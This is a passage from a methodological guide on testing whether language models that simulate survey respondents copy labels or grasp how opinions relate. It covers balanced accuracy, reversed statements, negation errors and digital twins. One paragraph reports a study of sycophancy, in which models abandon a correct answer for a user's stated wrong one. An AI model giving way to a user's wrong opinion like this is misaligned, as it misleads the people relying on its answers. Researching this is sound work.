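The majority baseline puts a model at a disadvantage because the researcher knows the most common answer from the survey, while the model has to predict it. A model can therefore score below the baseline and still capture some differences between individuals. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people who agree with the query and the accuracy for people who disagree, helps to show this. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the copier is right for 86% of those who agree and 44% of those who disagree, so its balanced accuracy is 65%. Always answering "agree" is right for everyone who agrees and no one who disagrees, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. When both statements have the same share of agreement, the copier's balanced accuracy is (1 + r)/2 whatever that share is. Uneven labels don't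 inflate this figure, but the correlation does, so a model has to beat the copier's balanced accuracy as well.

This uneven accuracy is common. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured it across 279 tasks and ten models. They divided the spread of a model's accuracies on the labels by its overall accuracy, so a value of 0 means the model does equally well on every label. In the example above, the copier would score about 0.32 and the constant answer about 0.73. Llama-2 models still scored around 0.4 with eight examples in the prompt. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better, but substantial bias remained, even after calibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities to offset its preferences for certain labels.

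### Separating copying from understanding

A model may understand how two opinions are related and still fail to beat the copying baseline, and it may copy some of its answers even if it does beat it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found signs of both understanding and copying in the same model. He gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, followed by a query whose right answer was the other label. Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, even on tasks as simple as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu also read off which answer the intermediate layers favoured. It was the right one nearly 100% of the time midway through the network, but the repeated label had replaced it by the last layers.

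That model scored only about 50% with balanced examples too, so it often lost the right answer even without one-sided labels. The contrast is more convincing in Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced examples and 0% with one-sided ones. All six were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, the usual chat format reduced the loss to 18 percentage points. Still, the results show that repeating a label is poor evidence that a model failed to work out the right answer.

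The opposite error is to treat every answer that follows a stated opinion as copying. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer, such as B. For comparison, they removed the user's opinion and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's answer might change from D to B in both cases, but after the swap B is correct, whereas with the opinion the model has switched to the user's wrong answer.

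The researchers distinguished the two kinds of change by transferring internal activity from the original run into each of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the user's opinion reached the end of the prompt from around layer 12, but the model's answer was determined only from layer 17. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion. Mostly the same heads carried it when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element. These heads also scored low on tests for induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it before. So at least in these models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a stated opinion can influence an answer through its content. The experiments concerned a user's opinion on factual questions, and role-playing a person with given beliefs may work differently.

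Both processes can contribute to one score, so it is useful to estimate how much each contributes. A natural starting point is the copy rate, which *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines as the share of predictions equal to the label of the latest example. In an opinion test, this rate can be compared with the share of people who give both statements the same label, which is also the accuracy of a model that always copied the label.

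Suppose 90% of a model's answers match the stated label, compared with 65% of people's answers. If the answers the model doesn't copy match the label as often as people's do, the copied share c satisfies c + (1 − c) × 0.65 = 0.90, so c is about 71%. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that interprets both statements correctly but overestimates how often the two opinions go together would also match the label too often.

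Reversing the stated opinion separates the two. Suppose the researcher runs the test again with only the reversed framing in the prompt, and the model now repeats the label it sees in 30% of its answers. A copied answer matches the label in both runs. An answer that depends on the person's opinion, or on a fixed leaning towards "agree", stays the same when the framing changes, so it matches the label in exactly one of them. The two rates therefore add up to 1 + c:

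copied share = original copy rate + reversed copy rate − 1 = 0.90 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.20

On this estimate, the model copies 20% of its answers. In the original run, another 70% of all answers repeat the label without being copies. So 87.5% of the answers it does not copy (70 out of 80) go the same way as the stated opinion, compared with 65% among people. Most of the excess repetition comes from the model exaggerating the link between the two opinions, which the first calculation counted as copying.

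The estimate assumes that the model copies equally often in both runs and understands both wordings equally well. If it misses the "not" in a reversed statement, its answer will look like a copy. The copied share is also specific to the model and prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) scores blind copying separately from learning from examples and from knowledge stored in the model. In its experiments, training on prompts whose examples all resembled the query led to more blind copying than training on contrasting examples.

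## Checking items, respondents and examples for uneven label distributions

Copying labels raises a model's score only when the labels in a test happen to match, and a researcher can check for this before running a model. Uneven labels can come from the people who took the survey, the statements they rated, the answers in the prompt, or the answers in the fine-tuning data (examples for training an existing model further). Balancing one of these does not balance the others, so the researcher needs to count the labels separately for each.

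### People

Suppose a survey covers two groups of people. In the first, 90% agree with each of two statements, and in the second, 40% do. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated. Copying the label from one statement to the other is right for 82% of the first group and 52% of the second. If the sample contains equal numbers from both groups, copying is right for 67%, and the two answers have a correlation of about 0.27 because people in the first group are more likely to agree with each statement. Copying can therefore look nearly useless or quite accurate on the same pair of statements, depending on who took the survey.

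The belief survey polled crowdworkers in 2018, not a random sample of Americans. Its label shares and correlations describe those workers in that year, so anyone who gives the statements to other people should recalculate both.

Exclusions can also change the label distribution. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl dropped 220 of the 646 respondents to the survey on light electric vehicles because they had skipped a question or answered "don't know". Haller and colleagues used only politicians who had won a seat in the Swiss parliament, reasoning that they represent voters better than the full list of candidates does, and discarded neutral answers to the seven target statements. These exclusions make scoring easier but may leave a sample with firmer opinions than the population has. A useful table lists the share of each label for every statement, overall and by major group, before and after exclusions.

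### Statements and keying

With dozens of statements, it helps to have one number for how evenly people's answers are spread. Normalised Shannon entropy is a common choice. If a share pₖ of people choose label k, and there are K labels:

evenness = −(sum over all labels of pₖ log pₖ) / log K

The result is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if everyone gives the same answer. With two labels, an 80–20 split scores 0.72 and a 90–10 split 0.47. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used this measure to rank questions from a large German household survey before building digital twins of 500 respondents, because they wanted to know how many questions a twin needs. The same ranking identifies the statements on which a constant answer would score well. The measure ignores which label is common and how far apart the labels are. A split between "certainly true" and "certainly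 false" scores the same as a split in the same proportions between "probably true" and "lean true", so the full counts are still necessary.

Those counts can be hard for a model to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on an answer scale instead of text. The models received profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and predicted their answers to 68 questionnaire items. The answer frequencies of 163 other employees predicted each person's answers better than any of the models did. A statistical model that also used the profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Taking the frequencies from people outside the test sample, as this study did, keeps the baseline from using the answers it has to predict.

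The next step is to write down the keying of every statement. In the belief survey, "true" is always the consensus answer, though not necessarily the one most respondents choose. Many Americans would call the statement "God does not exist" false, for example. Still, a person who usually accepts the consensus answer gives the same label repeatedly. For the six Partisan statements, "true" is also the answer one would expect from a Democrat. These include the claims that human activity is warming the globe and that states with strong union protections have lower unemployment. A consistent Democrat answers "true" to all six and a consistent Republican answers "false", so any one label predicts the other five.

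Reversing half of the queries would remove this advantage. Someone who answers "true" to a query should answer "false" to its reversal, so copying can be right for only one of the two wordings. Its accuracy over both wordings is therefore 50%, however closely the opinions are related.

The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that researchers often use to place models on the political spectrum, has a milder imbalance. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the statements by hand and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on 20, while the other 6 have no clear political direction. They scored mild agreement as one point and strong agreement as two, in the direction of the statement. A respondent who mildly agrees with everything therefore scores (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26 points to the right of centre on a scale from −2 to +2.

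Almost all of this shift comes from the social statements, of which 25 are right-coded and 10 left-coded. The economic statements split 11 to 10. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42, so the imbalance can't have produced their left-wing results. If anything, a tendency to agree would have masked part of the lean. The choice of statements also affects such profiles in other ways, even when the keying is balanced.

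An imbalance that shifts an agreeing respondent's score does not necessarily help a model that copies. The shift depends on the difference between the two counts, whereas copying benefits when the stated opinion and the query have the same keying. If a researcher picks two different statements at random from a questionnaire with a statements keyed one way and b keyed the other, the chance that they match is:

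share of same-keyed pairs = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b − 1)]

The table applies this to the questionnaires above. The percentages are calculated here from the published counts.

| Questionnaire | Keyed one way | Keyed the other way | Same-keyed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief survey | 64 | 0 | 100% |
| Political Compass, all political statements | 36 | 20 | 53% |
| Political Compass, social statements | 25 | 10 | 58% |
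| Political Compass, economic statements | 11 | 10 | 48% |
| Lithuanian survey, attitudes to change | 13 | 5 | 58% |
| Lithuanian survey, engagement with change | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| Lithuanian survey, work performance | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Lithuanian survey, work engagement | 17 | 0 | 100% |

A model that copies labels would gain little on the Political Compass, despite the test's reputation for being lopsided. The Lithuanian survey has 13 reverse-keyed items out of 68, but all 13 are in two of its four scales. A test that drew both the stated opinion and the query from one of the other two scales would have the same problem as the belief survey.

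A written record of the keying also prevents scoring mistakes. In an earlier audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reversed the human answers to those 13 items but not the models' answers. Correcting this changed the models' ranking but not the audit's main conclusion.

### Answers in the prompt

A survey can have balanced labels overall even when the labels in individual prompts are uneven. Suppose half of the respondents agree with all ten statements and the other half disagree with all ten. Every statement then has a 50–50 split, but each person's prompt contains the same label nine times before the query. The researcher should therefore count labels in each prompt and note which answer the model would give if it copied the most common label, the latest label, or the label of the statement most similar to the query. The researcher can then check whether the model does worse on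 the prompts where these labels are wrong.

Haller and colleagues' Questionnaire Modeling method measures a model's bias on a political question, meaning how far the model's answers differ from a population's. A prompt with one politician's 60 earlier answers pushes the model towards that politician's views. To average out this influence, they repeated the prediction for 192 politicians and compared the average predicted probability of "yes" with the share who had said "yes".

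Averaging reduces the influence of any one person's opinions, but it doesn't remove label copying. Suppose a model always repeats the last label in the prompt, and half of the politicians answered "yes" to the question with that label. The model will then average 50% "yes" on every target statement. If half of the politicians support a statement, the model's measured bias is zero, even though it ignored the statement. But 88.9% of them said "yes" to the statement about digitalisation, so the same copying looks like a political bias of 39 percentage points against digitalisation.

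The Swiss questionnaire offers some protection because its questions point in different directions. One of the first two asks about raising the retirement age and the other about more money for health insurance subsidies, so a consistently left-wing politician would probably say "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Most prompts should therefore contain a fair number of both labels. But the questions came in the same order for everyone, so the same question always came just before the target. When Haller and colleagues rearranged or removed examples, the last one had an especially strong influence. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl shuffled the order separately for each respondent, which keeps this influence from always favouring the answers to one question, though it doesn't make the influence weaker.

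Counting the model's own answers is just as quick. In the Swiss study, the base version of OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered "no" in all 1,222 cases. The prompts contained plenty of "yes" answers, so this was not copying, and balancing the answers in the prompts would be unlikely to fix it. Llama 3.1 405B answered "yes" 640 times and "no" 582 times.

Haller and colleagues also replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, which balances the two labels on average and removes their connection to the person. They then measured how much each model's bias score varied over 50 rewordings of a target statement. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 25.2 points without examples, 21.5 with random answers and 21.7 with real ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 30.1, 19.9 and 11.5. Seeing a list of "yes" and "no" answers makes a model's output more stable even when the answers are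 random, and only the larger model was much more stable with real answers than with random ones.

Digital twins take the same idea further, with prompts that may contain hundreds of a person's answers. Many studies use Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an evaluation by Peng and colleagues (2025) in which twins built from the full answer history had an accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match and near misses get partial credit. Accuracy was 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. About 88% of the twins' advantage over random answering therefore required no knowledge of the individual, because a random baseline is too easy to beat when some answers are much more common than others.

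Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also compared twins with random simulations, and reported two kinds of correlation. Item-level correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question have twins that also gave higher answers. Profile correlation measures whether a twin's answers rise and fall from question to question as the person's do. On 17 decision tasks, profile correlations were medium to large, but most item-level correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random. Twins that all gave the average answer to each question would show the same contrast, because their answers would vary across questions as a typical person's do but would not differ between people. Item-level correlation is therefore the figure to check in a test of individual opinions.

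Some studies vary the form of the history given to the model, which affects how many labels it sees. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's experiments, twins given all of the ranked questions were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary of the person, for all three models tested. Copying labels from the raw answers could explain part of the advantage, but so could the detail that a summary leaves out. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, found the opposite with two small GPT-5.4 models and 100 people from Twin-2K-500. The models were 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate with a written profile in three parts (background, decision-making and preferences) than with the raw transcript. They compared all conditions on the same people and questions, so differences in the human answers can't explain the gain. However,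 they didn't compare any condition with a rule that gives the majority answer or copies a label, and most of the gain came from questions about prices.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl chose Cohen's kappa, a score that accounts for uneven answers. It compares the agreement between two sets of answers with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs in each set. Always giving the majority answer scores 0, however common that answer is. As with balanced accuracy, copying can still score well. If the same share of respondents agree with two statements, a copying rule's kappa equals the correlation between the respondents' answers to them, so it would be 0.3 in the examples with a correlation of 0.3.

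### Answers used for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bias a model toward a label. Chuang and colleagues trained ChatGPT on examples that paired a person's demographics and a statement with that person's answer. After a pilot run in which the model mostly gave the most common answer, they repeated examples with rare labels (upsampling) until all six labels were equally common. With upsampling, the error on the Ghost queries was 1.29 after training on a related opinion and 2.31 after training on an unrelated one. On the Partisan queries, the two errors were much closer, at 1.25 and 1.35.

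The side effects of upsampling depend on how rare the rare labels are, so researchers should first count the examples and people behind each label. If 300 people answered "certainly true" and 20 answered "lean false", each "lean false" answer must appear 15 times to balance the labels. Chuang and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, so a model would see each of those answers about 45 times. It might then learn the quirks of those 20 people instead of why people in general lean towards "false".

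Equalising the labels also changes the probabilities that a model learns. Suppose 70% of all respondents answer "true", and in one demographic group 85% do. To equalise the two labels, the researcher must weight each "false" answer more heavily than each "true" answer. The group's odds change from 85 : 15 to (85/70) : (15/30), and a model that learned perfectly from this data would put the group's share of "true" at about 71%. If the model returns probabilities, the researcher can recover the 85% by multiplying them by the original label shares, 70% and 30%, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. This correction isn't possible if the model returns only an answer.

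Upsampling doesn't rule out copying. It makes each label equally common across the whole training set, but a given person's demographics still appear with only one label. A model could learn to associate those demographics with "probably false", for example, and repeat that label when asked about another statement. To apply the balanced check to fine-tuning, researchers would also have to add each person's opinion in its reversed framing to the training data.

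### What equal labels cost

A test set with equal numbers of each label no longer represents the population. If 80% of people agree with a statement and the researcher keeps equal numbers on both sides, those who disagree make up half of the test set instead of a fifth. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell the two sides apart, but it misrepresents how well the model would do in a real survey. A sensible compromise is to run the test on the original sample, report results separately for each human answer, and use a label-balanced subset only to check for copying.

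A model whose answers are adjusted afterwards to match how often people give each answer can still assign those answers to the wrong people. Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' personality answers so that each answer was about as common as among the human respondents. This consistently lowered the item-level correlations. Removing each question's average error instead brought the overall distribution closer to the human one but barely changed those correlations.

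Evening out the labels can also remove real information about a person. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is a well-documented response style among survey respondents. If someone agrees with 80% of statements whatever they are about, always predicting "agree" for that person is right 80% of the time without using any information about their opinions. That may be enough for a company that wants to fill in missing survey answers, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether the model relates one belief to another.

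Researchers can estimate how much a model relies on such habits by shuffling each person's labels among the statements in the prompt. Shuffling keeps the counts of "agree" and "disagree" answers the same but removes the information about which opinions the person holds. If accuracy stays the same, the model was probably using only the person's overall habits. If accuracy falls, the pairing of labels with statements mattered, though the model might still have been copying the label of the most similar statement.

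Balanced contexts have a related drawback, which is that they hide which respondents tend to answer "true". Every stated opinion appears in both framings, so every prompt contains equal numbers of "true" and "false" labels. The prompt also attributes to respondents answers they never gave. A strongly acquiescent respondent might have agreed with both the original statement and its reversal, but the balanced prompt presents that respondent as rejecting one of them. Some of the accuracy that a model loses under balancing may therefore have come from a real habit of the respondent.

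## Writing reversed statements and checking that the model understands them

A balanced context attributes answers to people who never gave them, so the control assumes that a person would give the reversed statement the opposite label. It also assumes that the model reads the reversed statement correctly. If either assumption is wrong, accuracy can fall even when the model isn't copying labels.

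### Four ways to reverse a statement

The simplest way to reverse a statement is to add or remove "not". All 12 Ghost statements in the belief survey contain a negative word, so reversing them makes them easier to read. For example, "No one is able to converse with the dead" becomes "Some people are able to converse with the dead". None of the six Partisan statements contains "no" or "not", so reversing them this way makes them harder to read. Words like "nobody" and "always" need care. The reversal of "Nobody can sense water using only a forked stick" is that somebody can, not that everybody can.

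A second way is to replace a word with its antonym, such as "fewer" with "more" or "decreased" with "increased". This avoids "not", but many words have no clear opposite. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people firmly associate only a few pairs, such as "good" and "bad", and disagree about the opposites of many other words. An antonym can also carry political cues that the original word lacks.

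To reverse a comparison, the researcher can swap the two things compared. "President G. W. Bush deported fewer undocumented immigrants than President Obama" becomes "President Obama deported fewer undocumented immigrants than President G. W. Bush". Both versions use the same words, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

The last way is to reverse the answer scale without changing the statement. If 5 normally means strong agreement, the researcher can define 1 as strong agreement for the stated opinion and change the person's 5 to a 1. The opinion stays the same, but the model has to use one scale for the stated opinion and another for the query. This works only with numbers or letters, because a verbal label such as "certainly true" already has a meaning. Listing the same options in the opposite order does not reverse the scale, because each label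 keeps its meaning.

### Statements that can both be false

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* defines them, exactly one of two contradictories is true, while two contraries can't both be true but can both be false. "Alive" and "dead" are contradictories, and "tall" and "short" are contraries, because a person of average height is neither.

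The gun-control pair from the belief-network experiment consists of the claim that states with strict gun laws have fewer gun deaths per head and the claim that they have more. These claims are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false. Both are false if strict gun laws make no difference.

Suppose a person assigns a probability of 60% to fewer deaths, 30% to no difference and 10% to more deaths. Suppose also that people say "lean true" for probabilities from 50% to 70%, "probably true" from 70% to 95% and "certainly true" above 95%, with matching limits for the false labels. The table shows when each statement is true and which label this person should give it.

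| States with stricter gun laws have... | If fewer deaths (60%) | If no difference (30%) | If more deaths (10%) | Probability that the statement is true | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer gun deaths | true | false | false | 60% | lean true |
| more gun deaths | false | false | true | 10% | probably false |
| not fewer gun deaths | false | true | true | 40% | lean false |
| at least as many gun deaths | false | true | true | 40% | lean false |

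Mirroring a label means replacing it with the one equally far from the middle on the other side, so that +1 becomes −1. If the researcher mirrors "lean true", the prompt attributes to this person the view that it is "lean false" that stricter states have more deaths. That label stands for a probability of 30% to 50%, but the person gave 10%. The size of the mistake is easy to calculate:

probability of "more" = 1 − probability of "fewer" − probability of no difference

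Mirroring leaves out the last term, so it overstates the probability of "more" by exactly the probability that neither statement is true.

The mistake is worse for people who reject the original statement. Someone who gives 10% to fewer deaths, 80% to no difference and 10% to more would call "fewer" probably false. The mirrored label for "more" is then "probably true", but the person would call that probably false too, so the label is four points off on the scale from −3 to +3. A model that followed this prompt correctly would role-play someone who thinks strict gun laws probably go with more deaths, when the person thinks they probably make no difference.

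The example that Chuang and colleagues print avoids the problem, because the person in it is certain that stricter states have fewer deaths and must therefore be certain that "more" is false. But someone who is certain that "fewer" is false may think gun laws make no difference, rather than that "more" is true. If the researchers mirrored every label this way, respondents with that view were assigned an opinion they didn't hold. Along with copying and the extra length, this could help explain why the balanced prompt did so badly on some Partisan statements.

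Some contraries cause little trouble in practice. "Bush deported more people than Obama" and "Obama deported more people than Bush" would both be false if the two had deported exactly the same number, but hardly anyone believes that, so mirroring the label introduces almost no error. The researcher should ask how many people could sensibly reject both statements.

Where that number is large, a contradictory is better. In the table, "not fewer" has a probability of 40%, the complement of 60%, so the mirrored label is right. But a contradictory is harder to read. A prompt for a believer in gun control would contain "it is probably false that states with stricter gun control laws do not have fewer gun deaths", and the reader has to combine "false", "not" and "fewer". Boise State University's *Design Surveys Using Evidence-Based Principles* advises against even milder combinations, such as "not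 terrible". "At least as many gun deaths as other states" means the same as "not fewer" and contains no negative word, though it is longer.

The extra difficulty also affects some simulated people more than others. Someone who accepts the original statement gets "false" and "not" in the reversed framing, while someone who rejects it gets "true" and "not". With the Ghost statements it is the other way round, because the originals already contain the negative word. If a model makes more mistakes with double negatives, it will do worse for people on one side of the issue, which can look like a difference in how well it understands their opinions.

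On scales with a neutral point, reversing a statement does not change a neutral person's label. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, an answer x becomes 6 − x, so a 3 stays a 3 and a balanced context shows "neutral" twice. The researcher should leave neutral people out of the check for copying or report them separately.

### "Should" and "should not"

Policy questions often ask what a government should do, and "should" and "should not" are contraries too. A person who thinks a city may either ban cars from its centre or allow them can reject both "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars". The contradictory of the first statement is "The city need not ban cars".

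This matters for interpreting an experiment in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026). The researchers gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposed action. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The proposal was either that he should rob it or that he should not. Each model answered each version 30 times, and the researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action.

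By this count, four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time when the proposal contained "should" and 77% of the time when it contained "should not". For eight American commercial models, the rates were 25% and 34%. For a third group, of Chinese models, the rate fell instead, from 37% to 21%.

Elkins and Chun point out that rejecting a prohibition is not endorsement, so the yes/no count gives only an upper limit on endorsements. To see how much it overcounts, two coders read 198 of the answers along with the models' reasons. Of the 102 answers counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not. Only one of the 198 answers expressed the view that the action was allowed but not required, so that view explains very little of the overcount. In 25 of the 39 cases, the coders judged that the model opposed the action. The models had to give a one-word answer before any reasoning.

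The sample included two more complicated wordings, and the researchers deliberately oversampled negated proposals, so 38% is not the error rate for a simple "should not". The correction is still large. After adjusting for the sampling, they estimated genuine endorsement across all the models at 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a drop in contrast to the jump from 24% to 77%.

In their raw answers, the small models disagreed with about 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. Elkins and Chun call this negation-blindness, but a model that understood "not" and was biased toward answering "disagree" would produce the same totals. An experiment meant to detect misread negations has to rule out this bias.

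### How people read reversed statements

People don't treat reversed statements as exact opposites either. "Allow" and "ban" contradict each other about as directly as policy words can, but Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016) report in *Positive vs. Negative*, a study of websites that match voters with parties, that answers differ systematically between questions about allowing cars into the city centre and questions about banning them from it.

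Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, examined a fatigue questionnaire that 700 Dutch patients had filled in. Half of its 20 items were about fatigue and half about fitness. For each pair of items, the researchers counted the patients whose answers were at least three points apart on the five-point scale after adjusting for the items' direction. The average rate was 5.4% for the ten pairs with the most nearly opposite content, such as being able to do only a little and being able to take on a lot, and 5.0% for pairs that pointed the same way but asked about slightly different things. (These averages are calculated here from the published rates.) Reversing an item therefore reduced consistency about as much as slightly changing its subject. Van Sonderen and colleagues concluded that reversed items add inattention and confusion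 without preventing response bias, and recommended wording all items in the same direction.

Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, reviewed the same debate but recommended that researchers keep using reversed items, with caution, because they help control acquiescence and cover more of the subject. But according to *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, they advise against reversals that merely negate another item. The Rasch analysis found that "My life has no clear purpose" performed poorly because it was this kind of reversal.

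Neither recommendation carries over directly to tests of language models. A test of a model needs reversals to expose copying, even if they are a nuisance. A plain negation that adds nothing to a questionnaire can be useful in a prompt, where the aim is to repeat the same opinion rather than cover more of the topic.

Researchers also disagree about what causes human errors. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, found that the pattern of errors in their experiments fitted the number of mental steps people needed to compare a statement with their own belief, and that inattention and acquiescence could not account for it. Elek and colleagues add that some apparent errors are logical answers. A person of average height can consistently reject both "I am tall" and "I am short", and the answers look inconsistent only if we assume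 that rejecting one statement means accepting the other.

In ordinary English, people can misunderstand even a logically exact reversal. Elek and colleagues describe how people tend to take "I am not big" to mean "I am small", but don't take "I am not small" to mean "I am big". Similarly, a reader might take "not fewer deaths" to mean "more deaths", which is a contrary of "fewer deaths" rather than its contradictory.

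### How often models misread reversals

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct early test on political opinions. The team collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote two reversals. The first reversal added a word such as "not". The second had to avoid negation words, so the writers changed the main verb if they could, the most important adjective if they couldn't, and otherwise as little as possible. The team then translated everything into English.

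Ceron and colleagues asked six models and six students whether they agreed with the statements, then used Cohen's kappa to compare the answers to each original statement with the answers to its variants. The answers to a statement and its reversal should differ, so a more negative kappa is better for reversals.

| | Paraphrase | Reversal with "not" | Reversal without a negation word |
|---|---|---|---|
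| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The best model handled paraphrases as well as the students did but was much worse at reversals. Wording the reversals without "not" didn't help much, so its errors can't have come only from overlooking that word.

These models are now of historical interest, and their scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. Kappa reaches −1 for perfect reversal only if a respondent agrees with half of the original statements. Someone who agrees with 80% of the originals and always gives the opposite answer to the reversed statement has a chance agreement of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a kappa of −0.32 / 0.68, or about −0.47. Some of the models' weak scores may therefore arise because the models agree with most policies. Flipping the answers to the reversed statements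 before calculating kappa avoids this effect, because a perfectly consistent respondent then scores 1.

Newer models still make many mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models repeated the original answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher. These rates probably overstate how often a model would misread a sensible negated statement about somebody's beliefs, because people rarely ask questions like the one about Spain and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

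In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more natural sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a...", and checked whether a model gave the correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one. Six open models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation and 45% to 58% with it, where chance is 50%. Yet adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of the sentences. The models had processed the "not", but in their later layers a simple association, such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog", often outweighed it. Blocking part of the processing in those layers raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

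The form of the negation also makes a large difference. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements about what is probable or certain. The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but only 33.6% of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped from 78% to 21%. Much of this drop may be due to an ambiguity in English, since people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect a yes. A reversed statement in a prompt doesn't have that ambiguity.

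Another of their comparisons is more relevant to opinion prompts, which use "true" and "false" as labels. Accuracy was 71.0% for questions with "Is it true that" and 58.4% for those with "Is it false that". The label "false" is a kind of negation, so even a reversed framing without "not" is harder for a model whenever it changes "true" to "false".

Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or down where they could, which may have affected the models' answers. In Elkins and Chun's dilemmas, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering changed its answers much less between wordings than the version that doesn't (0.20 against 0.47, where 1 is a complete reversal). A comprehension check should therefore use the same model and reasoning settings as the opinion test.

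### Telling a misread negation from a copied label

A model that misses the "not" in "It is probably false that ghosts are not real" will conclude that the person doesn't believe in ghosts, and its answer to the query about talking to the dead will look as if the model had copied the label.

A test on plain facts shows whether the model understands the wording. The facts should be invented so that the model can't answer from memory. For the gun-control pair, the researcher could write that state A has 3 gun deaths per 100,000 people and state B has 5, then ask whether it is true that A has fewer, more, not fewer, or at least as many. The prompt contains no opinions and no label to copy. Some prompts should give both states the same rate, because a model that takes "not fewer" to mean "more" answers incorrectly only when the rates are equal.

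Half of the correct answers should be "true" and half "false", and the researcher should score the two halves separately. Hasan and colleagues measure each model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and on questions where "no" is right, and use the lower of the two as its score. A model that always answers "yes" gets 0, and a model that guesses gets 50%. Only 9 of their 29 models scored above 50%.

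A model can pass this test and still misread the same wording in a longer prompt about a person, so the next step is to vary the stated opinion itself. Survey research offers a good design for this. *Misresponse to survey questions* (Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, 2018) separates errors caused by negations, by opposite words and by a change in the direction of the answer. Baumgartner's lecture slides on the same subject illustrate this with the items "talkative", "not talkative", "quiet" and "not quiet". An extravert should agree with "talkative" and "not quiet" and disagree with the other two. "Not quiet" is useful because it contains both a negation and an opposite word but takes the same answer as "talkative".

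The table applies the design to a person who believes in ghosts. It shows how four kinds of model would answer the query about talking to the dead. The right answer is "probably true".

| Stated opinion | Understands everything | Overlooks "not" | Misunderstands "imaginary" | Copies the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably true that ghosts are real | true | true | true | true |
| Probably false that ghosts are not real | true | false | true | false |
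| Probably false that ghosts are imaginary | true | true | false | false |
| Probably true that ghosts are not imaginary | true | false | false | true |

Each fault causes errors in a different pair of rows. Testing only the first two versions can't distinguish copying from overlooking "not", and testing only the first and third can't distinguish copying from misunderstanding the antonym.

Real models will show a mixture. If each wrong answer has only one cause, and each cause is equally common wherever it can occur, the researcher can work out the shares. Let e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the error rates in the second, third and fourth rows, after subtracting the error rate in the first. Then:

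copied share = (e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 2

share that overlooks "not" = (e₂ + e₄ − e₃) / 2

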